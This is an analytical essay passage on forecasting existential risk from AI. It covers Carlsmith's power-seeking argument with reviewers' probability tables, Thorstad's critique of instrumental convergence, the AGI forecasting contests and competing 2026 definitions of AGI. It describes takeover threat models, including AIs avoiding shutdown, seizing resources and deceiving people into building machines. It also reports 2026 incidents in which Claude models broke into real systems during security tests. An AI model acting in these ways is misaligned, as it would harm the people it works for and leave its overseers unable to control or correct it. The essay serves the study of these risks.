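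Starting from APS systems makes the second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build them, harder to defend. Being good at science or hacking doesn't imply having objectives, and an economy could in principle automate its most important work with systems that never plan. Carlsmith mentions translating and classifying proteins as tasks that don't seem to require planning. He also thinks that claims that machines must plan to do a task because humans do have a poor record.

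He still gave 80% to strong incentives to build APS systems, mainly because planning is so useful for work such as running a company or designing experiments, where trial and error is expensive. He uses "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, he says there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants them to be flammable. Similarly, companies might end up with strategically aware models without aiming for that, because they train them on huge amounts of internet text that describes the world the models operate in.

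The fifth premise is needed to establish that AI systems could overpower humans, because the definition of an APS system leaves this open, whereas Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to settling it. An APS system might be the world's best hacker and a mediocre strategist. Even a system that outperforms every individual worker may lose to a government or a large company with good technology, including AI that behaves as intended. It needs computing power, which costs money, and perhaps laboratories or factories, which are hard to hide. However, Carlsmith's premise covers the combined effect of many systems, so no single one has to take over the world. Humans could lose out to many competing AIs, none of which rules the others, much as chimpanzees have lost out to humans.

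### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the report and estimate the same probabilities. The reviewers included the philosophers David Wallace, Christian Tarsney, Ben Levinstein and David Thorstad, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance. The table lists most of them, ordered by the probability they gave premise 1, the timeline step. The column for the later steps gives the product of each person's answers to premises 2 to 6, except for Wallace, who gave no figure for premise 6.

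| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Disempowerment | All later steps | Overall risk, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 75% | 17% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 30% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 6% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 8% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 80% | 46% | 30% |
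| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 64% | 14% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 15% | 12% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.00003% | 0.00002% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 95% | 57% | 65% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 90% | 2.5% | 2% |

An anonymous computer scientist gave an even higher answer to the timeline question, over 99%, but may have meant over 0.99%. Nate Soares answered 85% to that question and put the overall risk above 77%. A separate panel of 21 superforecasters later answered nearly the same questions.

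Wallace is the least convinced that APS systems will become feasible, but he puts the risk once they are feasible at about twice Carlsmith's estimate. If he accepted Carlsmith's 65% probability of feasibility, his overall risk estimate would rise from 2% to 11%. Thorstad finds the timeline step more likely than Carlsmith does but rejects nearly everything after it. A reader who saw only the overall estimates would think Wallace and Thorstad were sceptical for roughly the same reasons.

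The timeline answers in the table differ by a factor of nine. The later steps differ by a factor of about forty even without Thorstad, whose figure is tens of thousands of times lower than the next lowest. Disagreement about when APS systems will arrive is therefore a fairly small part of the total disagreement. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and his total may not come from the premises alone.

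Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner and Wallace all expected longer timelines, but some of the disagreement about premise 1 is probably about the definition of an APS system. The computer scientist who answered 99% was hesitant about the definition, and on a loose enough reading such a system might have seemed almost possible already. Wallace suspected that nobody could build APS systems without understanding how AI goals work. If he is right, the date (premise 1) and the difficulty of alignment (premise 3) are related, because the knowledge needed to build APS systems would also help to align them.

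Asking two reviewers about a specific AI can show whether they disagree about when APS systems will arrive or about what counts as one. An example is an AI that runs a drug company's research better than any scientist but considers nothing outside the company. If both reviewers agree that it is an APS system but expect it thirty years apart, they disagree about dates. If one says it isn't strategically aware, they have been forecasting different things, and comparing their percentages won't resolve the disagreement.

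### How much planning is enough?

Thorstad wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and of how broad strategic awareness has to be. Garfinkel asked what role planning plays in the argument, and Lifland also found strategic awareness unclear. These concerns were reasonable because both properties come in degrees. A forecaster could use a weak sense of them in the first premise to judge that the system is easy to build, then use a strong sense later to judge that it is dangerous.

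Carlsmith anticipated this problem and named it as one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. He therefore tied his definition of planning to a prediction. Suppose a system is pursuing a bad objective, and its model of the world is good enough to show that gaining power would help. If the system plans in Carlsmith's sense, people should expect it to seek power by default. If they have no reason to expect that, the system doesn't plan in his sense.

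The strict reading keeps the meaning fixed through the chain but makes the first premise harder to confirm. To confirm that a machine meets the definition, observers would have to know how it behaves when power is useful and available, and they can't learn that just by watching it write software or book flights. That behavior is also most of what the later premises are about. The loose reading is easy to check but leaves open whether the system is dangerous, which the strict reading settles by definition. Most of the vagueness that the reviewers complained about seems to come from switching between the two readings.

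### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the best-known case against the second premise. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited job, that people could combine without building an agent with its own aims. If he is right, the world could have superhuman science and engineering with few APS systems.

Carlsmith replied with the example of a company that wants to automate its chief executive. One program proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks for other programs. No single program aims to make the company rich, but the combined system does, so it can be an APS system even though none of its parts is. He also thought many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve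 themselves or pursue unlimited goals, which the APS definition doesn't require.

The reply works if somebody connects the programs in a loop and lets it run, and less well if a person picks the plan each time. Carlsmith agreed that leaving some tasks to humans could be a useful check, but he expected competition to push those humans out because they would be the slowest part of the process.

So far the market has favoured agents. A June progress report from METR (2026) gives the example of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Such tasks are hard to complete without planning, and AI companies clearly have strong reasons to build systems that can complete them. This supports the planning half of the second premise better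 than the other half, since rebuilding a program doesn't require thinking about power over people.

### Catastrophe without an agent

An AI that does no planning could also be dangerous if people plan for it. An intelligence agency might have a system that is superb at hacking and manipulation but has no aims and no understanding of world politics. The agency's officers would choose the targets, decide when to hide and work out how to respond to setbacks. The system would meet only the first of Carlsmith's conditions, but the officers might use it to take permanent control of a country or, in the worst case, of everyone. Such a system might arrive well before an APS system, because it has to meet fewer conditions.

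The officers and the AI together have all three properties, so the definition still covers this case, but that doesn't help much. Engineers have to fix a badly aimed objective inside a machine, whereas courts, voters and whoever controls access to the system have to deal with a badly behaved agency. People also leave traces when they coordinate, and each of them can direct only a limited number of AIs at once.

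Carlsmith's figure deliberately excludes misuse. It covers only AI that seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend, so misuse belongs to the residual risk. Lifland's answers roughly indicate the size of that residual. He put the risk from Carlsmith's scenario at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40%. The anonymous computer scientist argued that misuse and misalignment are correlated. A government that uses AI recklessly against its rivals may also be the one that loses control of it, so forecasters can't estimate the two risks separately and add them up.

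### Thorstad on instrumental convergence

The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that agents with very different final goals would all tend to seek power. Thorstad accepts a weak version of this and denies that it gets anywhere near disempowerment. He separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
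- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. So the first claim doesn't establish the third, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe requires.

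Thorstad argues that pointing to misalignment doesn't close the gap, because misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The standard examples of badly learned goals involve very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys in a game when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

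He also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. They define the power of a state *s* roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the best total reward available from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power, and that agents with "most" reward functions therefore avoid being switched off, because being off leaves them no options.

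For example, suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states: off, in room A or in room B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. In four of them, a room has the highest reward, so most of these reward functions favour staying on.

Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With eight dream states and two rooms, the best state is in Dreamland in 80% of the possible rankings of the states. If counting reward functions were a good guide to what a trained agent will want, engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, but nobody believes they can. So counting reward functions seems to be a poor guide. Training doesn't pick goals at random, just as a decent person doesn't avoid preferring crime by luck, however many crimes he could have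 preferred.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. It is less serious for Carlsmith, who argued informally and called instrumental convergence an empirical claim that might fail. He also answered the example of human restraint by suggesting that people who seem uninterested in power may never have had an easy chance at it. Most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but they would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. Thorstad's bank robber is meant to block this reply, since he declines even when robbery is safe. The question is then how firmly an AI would hold the values that stop him. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence on that, because it shows only that the model can identify what people regard as wrong, which Cotra's imaginary Alex could also have done.

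Thorstad's third claim is also stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. It concerns agents whose own success would disempower humanity, while the fifth premise concerns the combined effects of many systems. If a million AIs each kept a little more money, access or influence than anyone intended, people could be left with very little, even if none of the AIs had the goal of ruling the world. This version requires less extreme goals, but it makes the fifth premise harder to defend, because people would have many small problems to notice before they were disempowered.

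### Whether APS systems exist now

The clearest evidence on advanced capability comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It took 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

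Anthropic concluded that Claude can do cryptographic research at the level of top experts. This falls slightly short of the definition, which requires outperforming the best experts, although the model did find something that two years of review had missed. It also falls short because people still did some of the work. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, the model kept responding that improvement was impossible until a researcher pushed it to try, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result.

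The gap is larger over a wider range of work. Before Claude Mythos 5's release, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model solved some problems that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR judged it "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

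Planning is the easiest condition to establish. If AlphaGo plans, so does an agent that spends days attacking a cipher, dropping ideas that fail and testing the ones that look promising. Strategic awareness is harder to establish. Current language models can discuss what they could do with more computing power, which meets the first half of Carlsmith's test. The second half requires them to use such knowledge when they make plans.

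Several incidents in 2026 bear indirectly on this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

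Carlsmith's list of ways an AI might seek power includes breaking into computers. But in these tests, breaking in was the task the models were given, rather than something they worked out would serve another purpose. The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get past real defences and ignore signs that they should stop, but much weaker evidence that the agents were making plans based on how useful power over people would be.

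APS systems probably exist on the loose reading, at least for some kinds of hacking and cryptography, but this isn't proved on the strict reading, which requires full automation and plans that take account of power. On either reading, the first premise is only that such systems will be feasible by 2070, and 65% would now be a strange probability to give it. Raising that to nearly 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other probabilities the same gives a risk of about 8%. Keeping them the same is questionable, however, because he was optimistic about alignment partly on the grounds that fifty years is a long time to make progress.

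### When the threshold is behind us

If something like an APS system already exists, its arrival has not been a catastrophe, and limited capabilities may be the main reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim is true, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

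The finding that the models were safe because they were weak doesn't count against Carlsmith's third premise, although a finding that they were safe because training had given them good goals would have. It means that a system can meet the APS definition, or come close, and still be too limited to do catastrophic harm, as one would expect from a threshold chosen to be necessary for danger but not sufficient. The later premises must therefore also cover the arrival of APS systems strong enough to be dangerous, which has no premise of its own. Carlsmith's 65% and 40% for the fourth and fifth premises already partly allow for this, but a forecaster in late 2026 would do better to state it as a separate step, because it is now the source of much of the uncertainty that came from the first premise in 2021.

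That step is hard to date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case for low risk with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists the possibility that they do among the case's limitations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much greater access to company data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, it didn't have enough difficult tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the tests alone.

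## AGI in the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy contests

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, but the Future Fund in 2022 and Open Philanthropy in 2023 asked only two questions: when people will develop AGI, and how likely a catastrophe is if they do. Both grantmakers offered prize money to anyone who could change their answers.

The Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held the first contest. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, published his own probabilities in September 2022 and listed the changes to them that would win $500,000.

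| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |

The top prize of $1.5 million was for moving either the 2043 figure or the catastrophe figure below 3% or above 75%. FTX then went bankrupt, and Beckstead added a note that the fund would probably never pay out.

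Open Philanthropy (2023) followed with a smaller contest, offering $225,000 for six essays. It kept the 2043 question and the catastrophe question. It reported that the staff who would judge the entries gave probabilities ranging from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

Beckstead's 15% risk assumes AGI by 2070, so it can't be multiplied by his 20%, which is the chance of AGI by 2043. He gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but he did say that AGI is about twice as likely to arrive in a year near the start of the period as in one near the end of the century. If the annual probability declines in a straight line and the total by 2100 is 60%, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, which matches his stated figure, and about a 42% chance by 2070. The risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 is then 0.42 × 0.15, or about 6%. Beckstead found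 Carlsmith's analysis persuasive but thought its 2021 total of 5% perhaps somewhat low.

Open Philanthropy's judges disagreed more about what would follow AGI than about when it would arrive. Their highest probability of catastrophe was ten times their lowest, while their highest probability of AGI by 2043 was 4.5 times their lowest.

Each essay for Open Philanthropy had to address only one of the questions, either when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, so no entrant had to use the same meaning of "AGI" for both.

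### A program for every job

Beckstead asked contestants to imagine a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Different programs could do different jobs, and whole companies might consist of AI managers and AI workers. He used this world only as a benchmark, and defined AGI as having arrived when AI drives a transformation as profound as such cheap labour would. He thought PASTA, Karnofsky's AI that automates science, would probably count even if it didn't automate every job.

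Open Philanthropy instead defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all "economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about what a human costs, or less.

If a company built such an AI and every government banned its use, it would count as AGI under Open Philanthropy's definition but not under Beckstead's, because the world would carry on much as before. An AI that did ten years' worth of science every year but couldn't learn to look after children, sell a house or run a restaurant might well transform the world enough to meet Beckstead's definition. It wouldn't meet Open Philanthropy's, because it couldn't do enough of the tasks people find valuable.

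In a footnote, Open Philanthropy called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept", said its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI, and welcomed essays about transformative AI, human-level AI or PASTA. That was sensible for a contest looking for new ideas, but it makes the judges' probabilities harder to interpret, because a judge who answered 10% and one who answered 45% may have been thinking of different kinds of AI.

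### Extinction counts as AGI

Beckstead worried that very strange events might not show up as economic growth, so he added that if AI causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential, this "automatically counts" as the development of AGI.

Beckstead's clause matters if, for example, an AI that is good only at hacking and biology wipes out humanity in 2050 without ever being able to do most people's jobs. Under the clause, AGI would have arrived in 2050. If AGI had to transform the economy, it would never have arrived, and the catastrophe would be part of the residual risk that neither question covers.

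Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them, AI transforms the economy by 2070, and 6 of those 40 end in catastrophe because people lose control of the AI. In 2 others, people lose control of a weaker AI by 2070, and it causes a catastrophe without first transforming the economy.

| | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with AGI | 40 | 42 |
| Catastrophes in those futures | 6 | 8 |
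| Risk given AGI | 15% | 19% |
| Risk from multiplying the two answers | 6% | 8% |
| Residual risk from weaker AI | 2% | 0% |

The total risk is 8% in both columns. The clause makes a catastrophe without AGI impossible by definition, so the residual of zero is no evidence that weaker AI is safe. The clause also makes it harder to forecast when AGI will arrive, because a forecaster must first judge how dangerous weaker systems are, and no trend in computing power or test scores measures that.

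Another problem is that the clause seems to cover any catastrophe that AI brings about, including through misuse, whereas the catastrophe question covers only loss of control. If a dictator used a weak AI to take power permanently, that future would count as having AGI but not a loss of control, which would raise the probability of AGI and lower the risk given AGI.

The extinction clause also doesn't cover AGI that arrives after 2070. Beckstead's forecast leaves about an 18% chance that AGI first arrives between 2070 and 2100, and his 15% estimate doesn't include those cases. Open Philanthropy's definition has no extinction clause, so its questions leave out an AI that is good only at hacking and biology.

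### Ten steps to 0.4%

One entry to Open Philanthropy's contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), interpreted the definition very strictly. It multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in semiconductor physics. They thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

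"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" interprets the contest's definition of AGI as requiring that AI already be doing human work on a large scale by 2043. It sets the maximum price of that work at $25 an hour, including computing, a share of training costs and a robot body where the job requires one.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
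| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry makes cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
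| A depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

They cited the record of self-driving cars as one reason for caution about algorithms. They listed 31 predictions, going back to 1940, of when such cars would arrive. By 2023, 27 had proved too optimistic and the other four couldn't yet be judged.

The step about learning is based on the observation that people learn skilled work by doing it, one attempt after another, over decades. An AI cook that has to bake a soufflé, taste it and adjust the recipe can't finish a hundred rounds much faster than a human cook. If AI learned in the same way, a system built in the 2030s wouldn't be a qualified chemist or lawyer by 2043. Developers would need a shortcut, such as realistic simulations or many copies that pool what they learn.

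Cost is the biggest obstacle on the list. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, because real neurons are far more complicated than artificial ones and keep computing when they aren't firing. That much computation would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023. Cotra's central guess for a transformative model was only 10¹⁶ operations a second, which would have cost about $25 an hour on the same chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed that AI might need much less computation than a brain, or much more, and expected chips to become perhaps 10 to 100 times more cost-effective. They combined these guesses to get the 16%.

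They raised the standard objection, writing that any framework with ten such factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that they had used conditional probabilities and worded the steps broadly enough to cover different routes to AGI. This defence is mostly sound. The 70% for war looks too low in the order listed, because if chip production has already grown massively, a war over Taiwan probably hasn't ruined the industry. But a footnote allows for a different order, in which the estimate for chip production already assumes peace. Setting all of the last five steps to 100% would raise the total only to about 1%.

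### Whether danger requires cheap robots

Someone who accepts the 0.4% and is certain that transformative AGI would kill everyone ends up with a risk of 0.4%, so the alignment step can barely change the total. But that figure covers only AGI that meets the strict definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders exclude, for example, an AI as intelligent as a human that advises governments and writes well-cited papers but takes enormous computing resources to run. The risk of a catastrophe from such an AI belongs to the residual.

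They justified this threshold by dividing the usual catastrophe scenarios into two groups: those in which a superintelligence does something exceptional once, such as designing a lethal virus, and those in which huge numbers of AIs do ordinary work and gradually displace people. They accepted that the price of AI labour is irrelevant to the virus scenario, and inferred that Open Philanthropy must be worried about mass displacement. That inference is doubtful, because Open Philanthropy asked about loss of control in general and its definition of AGI included "strategically valuable" tasks.

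One objection to their estimate is that AI can be dangerous without a cheap robot body. They expected some readers to think robots unnecessary and invited those readers to set that step to 100%, which raises the total only from 0.4% to 0.7%. But the same reasoning applies to other steps. An AI that designs a virus or breaks into a power grid doesn't have to cost less than a shop assistant, and nobody needs to run hundreds of millions of copies of it. The table removes the steps that such an AI doesn't need.

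| What the AI must be | Steps removed | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, embodied and running at scale | None | 0.4% |
| Cheap and running at scale | Robots | 0.7% |
| Able to learn human work quickly, at any price | Robots, running cost, production of chips and power | 9% |
| Able to learn human work at human speed, at any price | The same, and fast learning | 23% |

The last two figures are close to the 10% given by Open Philanthropy's most sceptical judge and to Beckstead's 20%. They are rough, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chances of derailment for a world heading towards cheap, widespread AI, and regulators would have less time to stop an AI that only has to exist once. Still, the definition of AGI could explain much of the gap between 0.4% and the funders' forecasts.

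Anyone who loosens the requirements for AGI in this way also has to reconsider the risk once it arrives. The 9% includes futures in which the AI costs a million dollars an hour and runs in a handful of data centres, where people could find it and switch it off. An AI without robots would also depend on people to keep the power on, which gives it a reason not to kill them. It might end this dependence by hiring people to build the machines it needed, or by deceiving them into doing so. The lack of cheap robots could therefore delay a catastrophe without preventing it, giving people time to notice what was happening.

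### The ten steps in 2026

AI has progressed faster since 2023 than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower still. Those who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies, and only by a little.

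The step about learning now looks much easier for work done on a computer. The model that found the attack on HAWK reached roughly the level of top cryptographers without twenty years of practice. Slow learning remains a problem for work where each attempt takes real time and nobody has a good simulation.

An hourly price is a poor measure of whether AI can compete with people on cost, because a fast model can do much more in an hour than a person can. The cost of a finished task is a better guide. The HAWK attack cost nearly $1,700 an hour, far above the $25 limit, but in Jaffe and Sherburn's research tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts.

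Robots have also improved, though the evidence covers their abilities and not their cost. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

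Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required much more than a robot that packs car parts well in a trial. They imagined a robot body that costs about $200,000 and lasts 20,000 hours, or $10 an hour, which leaves $15 of a $25 hourly budget for computing. For AI to do a tenth of the world's work, factories would have to make around 40 million such robots a year.

If a reader now treats the first three steps as certain, the other seven still multiply to only about 10%. That is too generous for physical jobs, but the calculation shows that the evidence has affected some steps more than others. AI has advanced most on the steps that matter for hacking and research, while meeting the strict definition still depends on factories, power stations and politics.

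### Whether AGI is a milestone

Both contests treat the arrival of AGI as an event with a date. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that idea in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025. Everyone could see that the first atomic bomb had worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. By contrast, they expect AGI to be harder to recognize and slower to have an effect, because no particular level of capability stands out and businesses take decades to make full use of a new technology.

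They divide definitions of AGI into three groups and find a fault in each. Definitions based on impact describe the world more than the machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it experiment on patients. Definitions based on the machine's inner workings are hard to test. Definitions based on benchmark scores encourage developers to build systems that score well but may be of little use elsewhere.

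AI Snake Oil criticizes definitions based on impact because people could confirm that a system meets them only after the transformation, and Beckstead's definition has this problem. Nobody can test an AI in a laboratory on nearly all valuable tasks, as confirming Open Philanthropy's definition would require, although that definition looks more like a property of the machine.

A forecast can still be useful when the boundary of AGI is blurred. A town can sensibly estimate its chance of a flood more than two metres deep, even though no exact depth makes a flood dangerous. Similarly, the danger doesn't have to jump at the moment AGI arrives for a risk argument to work, but the description of AGI must be clear enough that the date and the later probabilities refer to roughly the same systems.

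Narayanan and Kapoor pose a more serious challenge by distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. They argue that people can keep even a very capable AI under supervision, and that businesses will have strong incentives to do so. If they are right, AGI could arrive soon and the risk given AGI could still be tiny, so their argument counts against Beckstead's 15% for that risk more than against his 20% for AGI's arrival.

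Events in 2026 make that reassurance less convincing. The Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests had internet access because of a configuration error, which shows that people can give an AI power by accident as well as by choice.

### What people mean by AGI in late 2026

METR's *AGI* collects definitions of the term. The earliest, from 1997, required AI to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions set a threshold of $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. METR itself defines AGI as AI that can do almost all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months. This definition doesn't require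 robots, so a forecast of METR's AGI can omit the robotics step, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign a 60% probability.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale of AGI in 2023. An "emerging" AGI matches unskilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "competent" one matches the median skilled person. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd points out that employers hire specialists rather than people chosen at random, so it makes sense to compare AI with skilled workers. He notes that even the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper put AI at the emerging level.

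By September 2026 some people in the industry thought AGI had arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang agreed. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise the term, disagreed. He thought the model fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report.

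The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's own scale for AGI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, holds AGI to a standard close to Legg's full AGI. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) reports that he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test", a test of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity.

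| Meaning of AGI | Latest judgement or forecast |
|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Here already (Brockman, September 2026); not yet (Legg, the same month) |
| Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people can do | 50% by 2028 (Legg, September 2026); provisionally 65% before 2028 (Legg, November 2026) |
| Full AGI: the whole range of human cognition | Three to six years after minimal AGI (Legg) |
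| The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years away (Hassabis, October 2026) |
| A score of 100% on tests of ten cognitive abilities | GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) |

Legg's November figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, his estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis expects something similar to full AGI several years earlier, so the two DeepMind founders disagree even though both could be reported as expecting AGI around 2028.

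The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are hard to turn into a date for AGI, even though GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4 and has 43 to go. The ten abilities count equally, so a system that still scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, could never pass 90%, however much it improved at mathematics and programming. The scores are also from 2025, before GPT-6 Astra, so they can't settle the argument between Brockman and Legg.

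None of these dates can simply replace the timeline step in Beckstead's argument, because Beckstead's 15% is the risk given AI that has transformed the world. An AI that can do what most people do at a desk may not have done that yet. Multiplying Legg's 65% by Beckstead's 15%, to get a risk of about 10% from AI that arrives before 2028, would therefore combine estimates about different kinds of AI.

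## Superintelligence without a date in Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They don't give a date, whereas the contests asked for both a date and a risk. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president.

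Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" to mean a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every problem of prediction and steering, except problems where people already do about as well as anything could. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. The definition covers roughly the same systems as Bostrom's. It doesn't specify how the mind works. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, compares intelligence to an engine, since a rocket motor and a hamster's muscles both turn energy into motion despite having very little in common inside.

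Written as a chain, the argument has four steps, each of which assumes that somebody has built such a system by roughly current methods:

1. The system pursues long-term goals.
2. They aren't the goals its makers wanted.
3. Achieving them means taking resources and control that people need to stay alive.
4. The system wins the conflict that follows.

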